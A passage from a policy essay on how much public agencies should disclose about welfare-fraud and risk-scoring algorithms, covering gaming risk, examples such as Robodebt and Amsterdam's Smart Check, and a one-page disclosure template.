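Diakopoulos gives two other reasons for doubt. People cannot game a variable they have no control over, such as age. And some gaming is welcome, since a borrower who raises a credit score by paying bills on time has done what the lender wanted. Neither point covers a claimant who hides savings after learning that the model looks for them, so the risk depends on the particular item:

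| Item | Could a claimant use it to cheat? | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, target and reasons for them | Hardly | Everyone |
| Fairness principle and error rates by group | Hardly | Everyone |
| Types of variable | Sometimes, if staff cannot verify the answers | Everyone, with recorded exceptions |
| Share of applications above the cut-off | Hardly | Everyone |
| Exact weights together with the cut-off | Yes, for answers that are easy to change | Auditors, if publication would create a real risk |
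| Individual training records | Less a risk of cheating than of exposing private lives | Auditors under strict rules |

*Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* takes a more restrictive view, concluding from the risks of gaming, privacy, commercial secrecy and the difficulty of understanding complex models that full transparency should normally go to oversight bodies alone. This restriction is sensible for the last two rows of the table, but the concerns behind it are a weak reason to withhold the first two, because publishing the reasons for a fairness principle exposes neither personal data nor a working formula. Hayes and colleagues also accept limits on public access, but want organisations to record and justify each one and to let an auditor with real powers see what is withheld. Amsterdam took few risks by disclosing the principle behind Smart Check, because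 knowing that the city wants equal false positive shares does not help an applicant hide income.

### Seeing a problem and being able to change it

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that people who look inside a system may not understand how it behaves or where it came from, and that people who do understand it may have no power to change it. Disclosure can even put the burden of objecting on them, because an agency that has published everything can tell critics that they had their chance.

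Robodebt is strong evidence for this view, because it continued for years after its income averaging had drawn widespread public criticism. Smart Check is also strong evidence, because Amsterdam continued it despite the Participation Council's objections to its purpose.

An agency's disclosures can also narrow what people feel able to discuss. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines Allegheny County's own documents about its consultation. The county held six community meetings specifically about the project. One subject was whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters explained that it used only data the county already owned. That was a fair answer to a question about privacy, but it did not raise the question of whether removal was the right thing to predict. The outside groups named in the county's process evaluation included service providers, advocacy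 groups, foundations and a family court judge. The list does not include parents the county had investigated, though advocacy groups may have spoken for some of them.

Disclosure has worked better when the people who received it had some legal or political power. The UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applications into red, amber and green, partly by nationality. Campaigners learned of this and challenged it in court, and in August 2020, before a judge had ruled, the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool. The campaigners had to know that the tool used nationality before they could challenge it, but they also needed lawyers and a discrimination law they could use.

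Agencies can therefore make disclosure more useful by giving people a right to challenge the choices disclosed. The benefits agency could publish its design choices three months before launch, name the official who must answer objections, and let an elected committee postpone the system. If it published the same document a year after launch, readers might understand it equally well but would find it much harder to change the system.

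### A one-page disclosure

The template below combines the four parts of design publicity with the choices described in earlier sections. The example entries show what Amsterdam could have published about Smart Check just before the 2023 pilot. "To complete" marks answers the city would have had to add.

| Item | What the city chose or found | Main alternative, and the reason against it |
|---|---|---|
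| Purpose | Investigate fewer applicants, and reject a larger share of those investigated | Find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied: to complete |
| Target | "Investigation worthy", as staff judged past cases | A confirmed error in the application: to complete |
| Data | About 3,400 past investigations, more than half of them labelled worthy | A random sample of applications: to complete |
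| Variables | 15, including earlier benefits, assets and number of addresses | Age, which the city dropped after the Participation Council commented |
| Fairness principle | Equal false positive share, to spread needless investigations evenly | Equal false discovery rate, which the city thought too focused on efficiency |
| Cut-off | 0.56; number of real applications this would flag each month: to complete | A higher cut-off: to complete |
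| After a flag | One employee checks it, a second investigates and a third decides | The existing process, in which caseworkers choose whom to investigate |
| Test results | Nearly equal false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants, but a remaining bias against men | Correcting for gender as well: to complete |
| Known limits | Subjective labels, and training cases unlike ordinary applications | Not applicable |
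| When to stop | To complete | To complete |
| Who decided, and who answers objections | Names, posts and dates: to complete | Not applicable |
| What happened in use | To complete within three months of the pilot's end | Not applicable |

The agency should publish the page with any gaps visible, and write "we did not consider an alternative" where that is true. It can take names from its internal record of who made and approved each choice. Before publication, staff could give the page to ten claimants and ask them what the system predicts, how it can be wrong and whom to contact. If most cannot answer, the wording needs more work.

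Filling some gaps would help the agency itself. To complete the row on the cut-off, Amsterdam's analysts would have had to estimate how many ordinary applications would score above 0.56. They could have done this by running the model on a month of recent applications, and might then have noticed before the pilot that the model would send more people to investigators than caseworkers did.
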